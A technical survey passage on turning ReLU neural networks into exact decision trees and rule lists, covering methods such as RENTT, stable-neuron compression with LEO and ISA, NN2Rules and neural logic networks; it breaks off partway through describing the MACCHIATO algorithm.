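Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT on three small classification datasets and modeled runtime and memory use as powers of n, the number of hidden units. Runtime grew roughly as n^1.3 to n^1.5 for RENTT and about n^19 for ECDT. Memory use grew as n^1.7 to n^1.9 for RENTT and about n^8.7 for ECDT. If these trends held up to 10,000 hidden units, RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 GB of memory, while ECDT would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

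The prediction for ECDT is far too low. If the tree doubles with every unit, no fixed power of n describes its growth. On a log-log plot like the one used for the prediction, the slope of 2ⁿ is n × ln 2, which reaches 19 at about 27 units and keeps rising. Some of RENTT's advantage also comes from doing less work, since it skips every path that the data do not use.

Eight of the nine test networks had 12 hidden units, and their trees had between 39 and 398 nodes, compared with 8,191 for a full tree. The ninth network had 96 hidden units and used 54 features to predict the type of forest on small plots of land. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes.

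At least 6.4 million nodes in the forest tree, or 84% of the total, send all their samples the same way. Every leaf contains at least one of the 581,012 samples, so the tree has at most 581,012 leaves and 581,011 nodes with two branches. The remaining nodes have only one branch.

### Empty branches and impossible branches

RENTT leaves out a branch if no sample reaches it, even though other inputs might reach it. Suppose all the training data for the network with units A, B and C lie between 0 and 1 on both features. RENTT then finds only one activation pattern, with A off and B and C on. At x1 = −2 and x2 = −1, A is on and B and C are off, so the network outputs −10.2. The tree has no path for this input. Shortening the tree to its only leaf would make it output 4.88 here, changing the answer from "no" to "yes".

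Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the tree cannot make a prediction for an input with an unseen activation pattern. They suggest adding missing paths when needed, but this requires keeping the original network in memory to supply the weights. Without those paths, the tree matches the network only on inputs whose activation patterns occurred in the data.

The published trees have the same accuracy as the networks on every dataset. This agreement was guaranteed because the authors used both the training and the test data to decide which paths to build, so it does not show how the trees would handle new inputs.

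New patterns are a practical concern for the forest network. A path in its tree has about 100 nodes, so a tree with 7.6 million nodes needs at least 70,000 leaves. The average leaf therefore holds at most about eight samples, and a new plot of land could easily fall into a region that contains none.

Orfanos and Lelis use similar pruning and call it an approximation. They trained networks with 32 hidden units on eight simulated control tasks and dropped the branches that each network did not reach while running. Over 100 runs, between about 190 and 5,000 of the 4.3 billion possible activation patterns occurred, depending on the task.

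Chang and colleagues' pruning is safe because it removes a branch only after proving that no input can reach it. Monke and colleagues mention this option for RENTT but expect it to increase runtime and memory use significantly. In the forest tree, a program would have to check the missing branch at each of the at least 6.4 million nodes that send all their samples one way. Each reachable branch would then need its own subtree. Removing unnecessary neurons before the conversion would reduce this work.

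### Feature importance instead of the tree

Monke and colleagues consider their trees "too complex to understand" and summarize them with feature importance scores. A feature's effect is its weight in a leaf's linear function, which is how much the output changes per unit of the feature within that leaf's region. Its contribution is the weight multiplied by the feature's value. For a network trained to compute 4x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, the method correctly finds an effect of 4 for x1.

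These scores can be computed for a single input without a tree. Running the input through the network shows which units are on, and multiplying the corresponding weights gives the same linear function as the leaf. The tree is more useful for collecting the regions that the data occupy. When Monke and colleagues average the scores over the whole model, they weight every region equally, so a region with one sample affects the average as much as one with thousands.

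Monke and colleagues treat their RENTT scores as the ground truth and report that popular methods such as SHAP differ from them by more than 150% on real datasets. Part of the difference comes from how the scores are defined. Villani and McBurney show that within one linear region, SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between its value and a reference value, such as the average. RENTT multiplies the weight by the value itself. If the weight is 4, the value is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, SHAP gives 0.4 and RENTT gives 2.4. Both numbers are correct under their own definitions, and Monke and colleagues caution that "importance" has several meanings.

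### Does an exact tree explain the network?

Villani and McBurney argue that such trees are white-box models that allow us to "fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network". Nguyen and colleagues also favor trees, because trees convert easily into rules. Trees can also reveal facts about a network that are not obvious from its weights. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks behaved as a single linear function on the data, which suggests that a simpler model would have been enough. The number of samples in each leaf also shows where a network had little data to learn from.

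Weighted tests can also make a tree shorter. *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares two trees that decide whether to buy a car. The tree with single-feature tests needs three levels, while the one whose tests can combine two features needs two and is about 1% more accurate on average. The paper describes the shorter tree as arguably easier to interpret, but that tree's tests are statements like "fewer than three seats or low safety", which are much easier to read than a weighted sum of 54 features.

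The main objection to an exact tree is that it can be as hard to read as the network. In the forest tree, a full path has 96 tests, each with 54 weights and a constant, and ends in a leaf with a linear function for each of the seven classes. Following one decision therefore involves 5,665 numbers, almost as many as the 5,831 in the entire network, unless some tests on the path are redundant.

An abductive explanation (a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction) could be much shorter than the path, but it is harder to find in such a tree. Carbonnel and colleagues point out that checking whether the fixed values rule out a leaf is trivial when each test uses a single feature, but NP-hard in general when tests combine features. For weighted sums of real-valued features, each check is a linear program that can be solved efficiently, but a tree with 70,000 leaves may need tens of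 thousands of checks for each feature. The explanation would also only list at most 54 features, without showing how the network combines them.

An exact tree of weighted tests is therefore a useful explanation for people only when the network is very small or most of the tree's tests reduce to single-feature thresholds. Programs can use larger trees, as the faster verification of MountainCar shows.

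Orfanos and Lelis trained a MountainCar controller with one hidden unit, and its tree has a single weighted test of position and velocity. Velocity dominates the sum, so they dropped the other terms and obtained the rule "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise, accelerate right". The average reward fell only from 92.8 to 92.2, where 90 counts as solving the task. This readable rule is a threshold on one feature, and it only approximates the original controller. Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that they assumed their trees were interpretable without testing this.

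## Removing and merging redundant neurons inside the network

The equivalent tree of a ReLU network tests whether each hidden neuron's weighted sum is above zero. If the sum stays on the same side of zero for every input in the domain, the test always has the same outcome and the neuron's threshold is redundant. Such a neuron is called stable, and it is either always off, with an output of 0, or always on, with an output equal to its sum. A search for dead branches would drop these tests one path at a time, but finding the stable neurons first makes it possible to drop each test from all paths at once.

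In *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam (2019) used stable neurons to shrink networks without changing their output. They knew of no earlier work that did this. They then developed the method into an algorithm called LEO (Lossless Expressiveness Optimization), which *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) describes in full.

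### From three units to none

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units:

P = max(0, x + 1)
Q = max(0, 2x + 3)
R = max(0, x − 2)

The output is 3P + 2Q + 5R. On this domain, P's sum runs from 1 to 2, Q's from 3 to 5 and R's from −2 to −1. R is always off, so deleting it changes nothing. P and Q are always on, and 2x + 3 = 2(x + 1) + 1, so Q always equals 2P + 1. The output is therefore

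3P + 2(2P + 1) = 7P + 2,

and one hidden unit is enough. Since P always equals x + 1, the network can do without that unit too and compute 7x + 9 directly. The original gives the same score, because 3(x + 1) + 2(2x + 3) = 7x + 9. None of the three thresholds is left.

LEO does the same with any number of inputs. Suppose the weights w_i of an always-on unit i are a weighted sum of the weights of other always-on units k in its layer, so that w_i = Σ α_k w_k. The biases b do not have to match. Unit i's output is then

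h_i = Σ α_k h_k + (b_i − Σ α_k b_k).

Let v_ji be the weight that unit j in the next layer gives to unit i, and let c_j be unit j's bias. LEO deletes unit i and makes two changes for every j:

- Add α_k v_ji to v_jk, for each k.
- Add v_ji (b_i − Σ α_k b_k) to c_j.

In the example, α is 2, so P's output weight becomes 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, and the output bias becomes 2 × (3 − 2 × 1) = 2. (The pseudocode in the 2020 paper has a plus sign where the minus should be, which would give 7x + 17. The proof in the same paper has the correct sign.)

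A layer with d inputs has at most d linearly independent weight vectors, so it never needs more than d always-on units. If the layer has one input, a single always-on unit can replace all the others. Merging always-on units this way rarely helps a layer with 784 inputs and 100 units, because the units' weight vectors are usually linearly independent.

If all the units left in a layer are always on, LEO folds the layer by multiplying its weights into the next layer and removing it. If all of them are always off, the network's output is constant. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) uses folding in a proof about how many layers a network needs to find the largest of three numbers.

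### Proving that a neuron never switches

In the first layer, a unit's smallest and largest sums follow directly from the ranges of the features. In later layers the inputs are the outputs of other units, which depend on one another. For example, let x range from −1 to 1, and let a second-layer unit have the sum

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.6.

This sum reaches its maximum of −0.1 at x = 0.5, so the unit is always off. Three common methods give different upper limits for it:

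- Interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as independent. It combines the largest value of max(0, x), which is 1, with the smallest value of max(0, x − 0.5), which is 0, and gets 0.4.
- A linear program takes into account that both inputs depend on the same x, but it allows a unit to be partly on. At x = 0.5 it accepts 0.75 as the value of max(0, x), and gets 0.15.
- A mixed-integer program requires every unit to be either on or off, and gets the true maximum of −0.1.

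Only the mixed-integer program proves that this unit is stable. For each earlier unit with sum g, it uses a variable h for the output, a variable h′ for the amount by which the sum falls below zero, and a switch z that must be 0 or 1:

g = h − h′, 0 ≤ h ≤ Hz, 0 ≤ h′ ≤ H′(1 − z).

H and H′ are constants at least as large as the maximum values of h and h′, respectively. Setting z to 1 forces h′ to be 0, so the output equals the sum. Setting z to 0 forces the output to be 0. LEO maximizes and minimizes each unit's sum under these constraints, layer by layer. The solver can often stop early, because an upper bound below zero already proves that a unit is always off, and a single input with a positive sum shows that it is not.

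The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of units. LEO took about 28 seconds for networks with 50 hidden units and about seven minutes for networks with 200.

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced the separate programs with a single one. Their algorithm, ISA (Identifying Stable Activations), relies on the fact that two inputs are enough to show that a neuron is not stable, one that turns it on and one that turns it off:

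1. Run the training data through the network and record which neurons have been on and which have been off.
2. Search the whole domain for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state they have not yet been in.
3. Record the new states and search again.
4. When no input produces a new state, every neuron with only one recorded state is stable.

A network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 searches, and the solver can do them all in one run. LEO++, a revised version of LEO, then deletes and merges neurons one layer at a time. ISA's median speedup over the 2020 method was 83 times on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 183 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. This made it possible to analyze networks with two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100. Serra and colleagues stopped enlarging the networks when most MNIST runs reached a three-hour limit, and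 they acknowledge that the method does not work for very large networks.

Bounds that are faster to compute find some of the stable neurons. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) compared interval arithmetic with linear programs on 1,080 networks with two inputs. Linear programs roughly halved the gap between the lower and upper bounds and raised the percentage of provably stable neurons by 5.5 percent on average. The researchers left out mixed-integer bounds because computing them takes more time than it saves when searching for the input with the lowest output. These bounds may be worth computing for rule extraction, since one stable neuron can remove a test from a very large number of paths.

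### How training affects the number of stable neurons

Serra and colleagues tested LEO on MNIST networks with 784 inputs and two hidden layers. They varied the strength of L1 regularization, which adds a penalty to the training error in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Each row of the table averages 31 networks, and the counts cover both hidden layers.

| Units per layer | L1 weight | Accuracy | Always off | Always on | Able to switch |
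|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 96.68% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 4.2 | 1.0 | 44.8 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% | 10.8 | 9.9 | 29.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 97.62% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81% | 15.1 | 11.5 | 73.4 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 96.05% | 29.4 | 39.9 | 30.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 29.1 | 141.2 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 93.4 | 45.0 |

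Without the penalty, no neuron was stable. The penalty makes a neuron's weights much smaller than its bias, so the bias alone often determines whether the neuron is on. At each width, the lighter penalty improved accuracy and made some neurons redundant. The heavier penalty made many more redundant but reduced accuracy.

LEO removed all the always-off units, but it removed none of the always-on units because their weights were not linearly dependent. Merging works well in the one-input example but had no effect on these networks.

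The 2021 experiments had similar results on a larger scale. In large enough MNIST networks, LEO++ could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections at a level of L1 regularization that did not reduce accuracy. The experiments covered seven network shapes and three datasets, and in 14 of the 21 combinations, some level of regularization both improved accuracy and allowed exact compression.

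Kumar and colleagues combined L1 regularization with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, and found that more than 40% of the hidden units were always off in networks with 50 to 500 units per layer. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, seems to have the opposite effect. Plate, Hahn and their co-authors cite evidence that it produces networks with more linear regions.

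Magnitude pruning, a simpler method, removes the connections with the smallest weights. It is a poor substitute for a stability check, because an always-off neuron can have large weights. When Serra and colleagues set magnitude pruning to remove as many connections as their exact method, it left in place 18% of the connections that the exact method had removed.

### Removing always-on neurons that cannot merge

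*Linearity-based neural network compression* (Dobler and Lemmerich, 2025) removes always-on neurons even if their weights are independent. It replaces them with shortcut connections that carry their inputs directly to the next layer. If the layer before has p units and the layer after has q, the shortcuts need pq weights, however many neurons they replace. Removing each neuron saves p + q + 1 parameters, so the network shrinks if there are more than pq/(p + q + 1) always-on neurons.

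This could help with the networks in the table. In a network with 100 units per layer, the second layer has p = 100 and q = 10, so ten always-on neurons are enough. With the heavier penalty, that layer had an average of 57.7 always-on neurons.

Dobler and Lemmerich used a much simpler test for always-on neurons. A neuron passes if its weights and bias are nonnegative and its inputs are never negative. No neuron passed in any of the 61 trained models. Some may still have been stable, because the test ignores the upper limits of the inputs. For example, max(0, 2 − x) is always on for x between 0 and 1 but fails the test because its weight is negative.

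The practical version instead removes neurons that are on for most of the sampled data. Most of the 61 models kept their accuracy when compressed to a quarter of their size, but some lost up to 50 percentage points. The paper calls the successful cases lossless because they keep their accuracy, but their individual outputs can change.

### What removing neurons does for rule extraction

Each stable neuron removes one test from every path in the equivalent tree and halves the upper limit on the number of leaves. Always-on neurons have this effect even if they stay in the network. In the table's last row, 155 of the 200 neurons never switch, so the limit falls from 2²⁰⁰ leaves to 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. The tree is still far too large to read, and every first-layer test still combines up to 784 pixels.

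Merging two always-on neurons shortens the calculations behind later tests, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests, because the two neurons' own tests have already been removed. Merging helps more with extraction methods that write separate rules for each neuron, because those methods would otherwise have to describe each always-on neuron's output, which still varies.

LEO preserves the score, so it may keep neurons that don't affect the class. In the three-unit example, if x ranges from 0 to 3, LEO has to keep R, even though the output is always at least 9 and R could never change the class if every output above 0 means "yes".

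### Why a wider domain leaves fewer redundant neurons

A neuron that is always on or always off across a domain stays that way on any part of it. Widening the domain can therefore make stable neurons unstable, but not the reverse. In the three-unit example, the shortened formula 7x + 9 gives 30 at x = 3, but the original network gives 35 because R is on. If x can be any number, all three thresholds are needed.

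Kumar and colleagues measured this effect in an MNIST network with four hidden layers of five units. They let every pixel range from 0 to an upper limit and varied that limit.

| Upper limit for each pixel | Always off | Always on | Able to switch | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 64 |
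| 1 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 458 |

On the smallest domains, the network is a single linear function. On the full domain, where pixels range from 0 to 1, only three neurons are redundant. The other 17 could form 131,072 patterns, but only 458 occur. Most of the reduction therefore comes from excluding patterns that no input can produce, and finding those still requires checking individual paths.

The full domain includes many images that look nothing like digits. Serra and colleagues excluded some of them by requiring the pixel values to sum to between 15 and 320, the range in the data, instead of between 0 and 784. ISA became faster in about 70% of the runs that finished, with an average reduction in runtime of 17.7%.

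They also tried the shortcut of treating every neuron that never changed state on the training data as stable. This flagged 32% of neurons in the MNIST networks and about 41% in the CIFAR-10 networks. Only about 1% of the flagged neurons changed state on the test data. That error rate is low, but it only applies to images similar to the training data. RENTT's trees have the same limitation.

### Duplicate, constant and mirrored units

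An older line of research asks when a network has more units than its function requires, without limiting the domain. According to *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023), Sussmann settled this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Such a network can lose a unit without changing its output only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A unit has an output weight of zero, so it contributes nothing.
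- A unit's input weights are all zero, so its output is constant and can become part of the output bias.
- Two units have the same input weights and bias, so one can take over the other's output weight.
- Two units are mirrored, meaning that their input weights and biases are equal but have opposite signs. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one unit can replace both.

Restricting x to an interval does not create further redundancy in these tanh networks, because they compute analytic functions, and two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere. It can create redundancy in ReLU networks, where a unit can be exactly linear on the interval and bend only outside it.

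*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) points out that zero, constant and proportional units can occur in feedforward networks generally. Two ReLU units can be merged exactly if one's weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's. For example, max(0, 3x − 6) and max(0, x − 2) both switch at x = 2, and the first is always three times the second. In *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (2024), Ressi, Romanello and colleagues derive such merges from lumpability, a technique for combining states of a Markov chain that behave alike. Their method needs no data or retraining, but its conditions on the weights are strict, so they also tested approximate versions on MNIST.

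Two mirrored ReLU units with output weights v₁ and v₂ combine into a single ReLU unit with weight v₁ + v₂ plus a linear term, just as two hinges with the same threshold do. With many mirrored pairs, the linear terms add up to a single linear function, which two ReLU units can compute. Ten pairs therefore need at most 12 units instead of 20. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which zero, one or two extra units are needed.

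If v₁ + v₂ = 0, the threshold disappears from the output. Both neurons still switch at z = 0, so ISA would classify them as unstable and LEO++ would keep them.

LEO++ therefore does not always produce the smallest equivalent network. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find the minimum number of hidden neurons needed to approximate a given function within a set tolerance, even with a single input.

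### Neurons that are almost redundant

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, combine exact removal with approximate steps. Their method first deletes neurons that linear programs prove to be always off, and then does the following:

1. If a neuron is on for at most 10% of sampled inputs, lower its bias until it is off for all of them, and delete it. Skip neurons that would need too large a change.
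2. Merge neurons in the same layer whose outputs are almost proportional on the samples.
3. If a neuron is on for at least 90% of the samples, raise its bias until it is always on for them, within the same limit.

After changing a bias or merging neurons, the method adjusts the next layer's biases to offset the average error. In a small network with random weights, these three steps reduced the number of linear regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44.

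The researchers also tested networks with five layers of 25 units, trained on a two-input function with several peaks and valleys. Without L1 regularization, the average number of regions fell by 16%, from 6,717 to 5,670, while the mean absolute error rose from 0.023 to 0.101. With regularization, the number of regions fell by 18% and the error rose from 0.020 to 0.078.

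## Networks over categories and truth values: exact rule lists

A ReLU network usually still contains weighted tests after its redundant neurons are removed. If every feature has finitely many values, a program can turn those tests into exact single-feature rules, as Craven did for one unit with five yes-or-no inputs. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this for whole networks with several layers.

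Their method reads the weights of an existing network and needs no data or retraining. Every feature must be categorical and one-hot encoded, with one input per possible value. The input for the actual value is 1 and the others are 0.

### The tomato network

Lal and Mithal's example predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units, labeled here as U and V:

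U = max(0, 4 red + yellow + small + 2 medium + 2 big − 5)
V = max(0, 3 red + 2 yellow + 2 small + 3 medium + 3 big − 5)

The prediction is "ripe" when U + V − 1 is above zero. Only six inputs are possible:

| Color | Size | Sum in U | Sum in V | U + V − 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | small | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| red | medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| red | big | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
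| yellow | small | −3 | −1 | −1 | not ripe |
| yellow | medium | −2 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| yellow | big | −2 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |

NN2Rules describes the ripe tomatoes with two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big". One-hot inputs don't encode the order of the sizes, so the method cannot merge the two rules. A person who knows the order can shorten the rules to "red, and size at least medium". If the sizes are numbered 1 to 3, the second condition is the threshold size > 1.5.

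The table also shows a redundant neuron. U and V have equal outputs for all six tomatoes, so deleting V and doubling U's output weight preserves the score. A search for stable or proportional units would keep both, because they have different weights and both switch on and off.

### How NN2Rules builds the list

Checking every input is easy for six tomatoes but not for data with 100,000 possible inputs. NN2Rules fixes the features one at a time and stops as soon as the remaining ones no longer matter:

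1. For each feature, subtract its smallest weight from all its weights and add that amount to the bias. The sum stays the same because each feature has exactly one value. In U, red now has weight 3, medium and big have 1, yellow and small have 0, and the bias is −3.
2. Go through the values of the first feature. If a value already settles whether the unit is on or off, record a rule. Otherwise, add the next feature. For U, "yellow" is enough to turn the unit off, because size can add at most 1. Red tomatoes need the size too, which gives "red, small" (off), "red, medium" (on) and "red, big" (on).
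3. Store the unit's output with each rule. This is zero if the unit is off and the weighted sum if it is on.
4. Combine the rules of all units in the layer. Each combined rule fixes which units are on, so the sum of a unit in the next layer is again a weighted sum of the original inputs.
5. Apply steps 1 to 3 to that sum, and continue to the output.

V has the same four rules as U, so the combined list also has four rules, and two of them lead to "ripe".

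The fixed order of features makes step 4 fast. Two rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and the combined rule is the longer one. Six units with 100 rules each have a trillion possible combinations, but the combined list never has more than 600 rules.

However, the same order can split one rule into many. If the method had looked at size before color, U would have needed five rules instead of four. The Adult Income data, which Lal and Mithal use to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, has nine features, and the last one has two values. A rule that depended only on that last feature would become 54,432 rules, each with nine conditions. Any one of the first eight conditions in a rule could then be removed, because the neighboring rules already cover the inputs this would add. Lal and Mithal call this splitting fragmentation and leave a better ordering to future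 work.

The method also accepts hidden units with S-shaped activations, but it rounds their outputs to 0 or 1. The rules then match the rounded network rather than the original, whereas for ReLU networks they are exact.

### Rule counts and fidelity

Lal and Mithal tested networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four public datasets. They counted only the rules for the positive class, since every other input is negative by default. The shortened list contains only the rules that match at least one training example.

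| Dataset | Possible inputs | Distinct positive training examples | Rules, full list | Rules, shortened list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

The full list is always as accurate as the network, which was 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate than a decision tree trained on the same data. But on Adult Income, the full list is seven times as long as a list of every distinct positive training example. Most of its rules describe combinations of values that never occurred in the training data.

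The next table compares the fidelity of the shortened list, the decision tree and TREPAN, which learns a tree from the network's predictions. The last three columns cover only the test examples that the network misclassified.

| Dataset | Shortened list | TREPAN | Decision tree | Shortened list, errors | TREPAN, errors | Decision tree, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 99.2% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 98.2% | 85.5% | 83.4% |
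| Contraception | 95.9% | 93.6% | 82.0% | 93.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Nursery | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 94.5% | 95.1% | 93.1% | 53.8% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

This was a simplified TREPAN that used only the training data, so the original, with its extra generated inputs, might have done better.

Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the full list to make it easier to read, but the Nursery results are a reason for caution. The shortened list can differ from the network only on inputs that the 38 dropped rules covered, so those rules account for 46.9% of the network's test errors. Someone looking for the causes of those errors would need the dropped rules.

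### What binning removes

Lal and Mithal cut each numeric feature of Adult Income into three bins before training. Suppose the bins for age are "up to 30", "31 to 50" and "over 50". The network then receives the same age input for someone aged 31 and someone aged 50, and its rules can only have age thresholds at 30 and 50. The rules match the network at every age, but if the true pattern changes at 42, neither can represent it.

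The rules would not match a network trained on exact ages, because such a network can predict "no" at 35 and "yes" at 45, while a rule about the middle bin has to give the same answer for both ages.

Narrower bins lose less information but create more possible inputs. If four of the three-valued features in Adult Income had ten values each, the number of possible inputs would increase from 108,864 to 13.4 million.

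### Neural Logic Networks

Instead of translating a finished network, researchers can train one whose units already are logical rules. In a design by Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, each first-layer unit computes

Σ w_i x_i − (the sum of its positive weights) + 1

from yes-or-no inputs, and is on only if the result is exactly 1. This requires every input with a positive weight to be 1 and every input with a negative weight to be 0. With weights of 0.7 for "age ≤ 50" and −1.2 for "smoker", the result is 1 for a nonsmoker aged 40, 0.3 for a nonsmoker aged 60 and −0.2 for a smoker aged 40. The unit is therefore the rule "age ≤ 50 and not a smoker", and only the signs of its weights matter. The output is "yes" if any of the selected rules holds.

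*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) also uses a layer of "and" units followed by "or" units, but learns the thresholds for continuous features during training. Each weight in an "and" unit lies between −1 and 1. Its absolute value represents the probability that the rule places a requirement on an input, and its sign indicates whether that input must be present (positive) or absent (negative). An unmet requirement with weight w multiplies the unit's output by 1 − |w|.

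One of their examples is a unit with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". The unit outputs 0.85 for a light ball that is not green, and 0.35 × 0.85, or about 0.30, for a light green ball. Rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0 changes these outputs to 1 and 0, and the unit becomes the rule "ball and not green".

After training, the program simplifies the network as follows:

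1. Go through the weights one at a time. Try each at 0 and at 1 (or −1 if it is negative), and keep the value with the lower error on the training data.
2. Briefly retrain the thresholds and other continuous parameters.
3. Delete each weight whose removal does not increase the training error, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Delete rules whose training examples are already covered by another rule.

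Steps 3 and 4 resemble the redundancy tests for trees, but they check only the training data, so they can change the output for other inputs. For categorical features, the rules correspond exactly to the simplified network. Each rule has a confidence, calculated from the share of matching training examples that it classifies correctly.

Thresholds on continuous features stay slightly soft, so a condition can be partly true near its boundary. This can prevent the removal of rules that aren't needed to predict the class. If two rules each give a patient a score of 0.9, the "or" unit outputs 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Deleting one of them lowers the output to 0.9 and increases the training error, even though the predicted class stays the same.

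Perreault and colleagues saw this effect in data on 400 patients, some with chronic kidney disease. They merged five networks with 34 rules in total and pruned the result to 11 rules, but four were enough to classify every patient correctly. One of the four requires albumin in the urine, hemoglobin below 14.9 and a packed cell volume below 48.3. Another is "if diabetes, then kidney disease". Perreault and colleagues caution that perfect results on such a small dataset do not prove the rules correct.

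The next table compares these networks with XGBoost and with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), a similar network that uses a weighted sum of its rules. F1 is an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed positives and false alarms.

| Dataset | F1, Neural Logic Network | F1, RRL | F1, XGBoost | Rules, Neural Logic Network | Rules, RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 8.0 | 313.6 |
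| Chess endgames | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 9.2 | 461.8 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Wine | 94.4% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 29.4 | 38.6 |
| MONK-2 | 79.2% | 95.3% | 87.9% | 18.6 | 101.0 |
| Adult Income | 65.4% | 80.3% | 70.5% | 69.2 | 2,855.2 |
| Balance scale | 57.5% | 73.9% | 66.9% | 94.2 | 691.6 |

The networks do well when a short set of rules generated the data. In tic-tac-toe, the eight rules are exactly the eight ways for X to get three in a row. In one preliminary run, the rule "if a diagonal has no O, X wins" replaced the two diagonal rules and was just as accurate, because the data contain only finished games. On an empty board, the replacement rule would wrongly give X the win.

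Accuracy is much lower on the balance scale, which has 625 possible inputs and tips toward the side with the larger product of weight and distance. An exact rule list exists, but Perreault and colleagues say that a network could represent it only by encoding all 625 cases.

### Łukasiewicz networks

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks to become formulas in Łukasiewicz logic, where a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

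- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

For values of 0 and 1, these are the ordinary logical operations. The units in Leandro's networks limit their sums to the range from 0 to 1, so a unit with weights of 1 and −1 and a suitable bias computes exactly an "and" or an "or". For example, a unit that limits x − y to this range computes "x and not y".

Some units with whole-number weights cannot be written as a single "and" or "or". With yes-or-no inputs, for example, a unit that computes x1 + x2 + x3 − 1 is on when at least two of the three are "yes", which is a readable M-of-N rule. Leandro replaces such units with the closest available formula, which may only approximate the unit.

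Leandro compared three ways of pushing the weights to −1, 0 or 1, with ten trials each on six datasets. Two always produced whole-number weights, while the third did so in anywhere from none to all of the trials, depending on the dataset. Only one trial, on an artificial puzzle about robots called MONK-3, gave a formula that needed no approximation: "not (body shape or jacket color)".

The formula does not specify its shapes and colors, but an octagonal body and a blue jacket would fit the puzzle's standard definition. Its accuracy is 97.2%, and Leandro attributes the errors to noise in the labels. A simpler explanation is that the formula omits part of the definition, which also includes robots with a green jacket and a sword. Omitting that part misclassifies 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%.

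One unit in this network computes "y and y", where y is the output of an earlier unit. The unit is redundant if y is always 0 or 1, but it turns a truth value of 0.6 into 0.2, so whether it can be removed depends on the input domain.

The method that found the MONK-3 formula averaged 71.4% accuracy on that dataset, the highest average for any method on any of the six datasets. On MONK-2, the best average was 70.4%, while always choosing the more common class gives 67.1%. These results are poor, but Leandro does not report the accuracy of ordinary networks on the same data, so it is unknown how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

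Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of the 22 inputs and is 85% accurate on test data. It is not a typical result, since ten trials of the same method on this dataset all had an accuracy of 60%. It also isn't a set of threshold rules, because "and" adds truth values together when they lie between 0 and 1. For a patient with no blocked vessels, no sign of reduced blood flow during exercise and some chest pain, the formula's output is

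blood pressure − maximum heart rate,

with both scaled to run from 0 to 1 and negative results set to 0. Predicting disease above 0.5 is therefore a weighted test of two features.

### Boolean circuits compiled into ReLU networks

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, learn the formula first and then build a ReLU network that computes it. Their algorithm, MACCHIATO, works with yes-or-no inputs and starts with a formula that always outputs "no":

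1. Mark the training examples that the current formula gets wrong.
2. Find up to K inputs that have the most influence on these errors, by comparing examples that differ in only one input.
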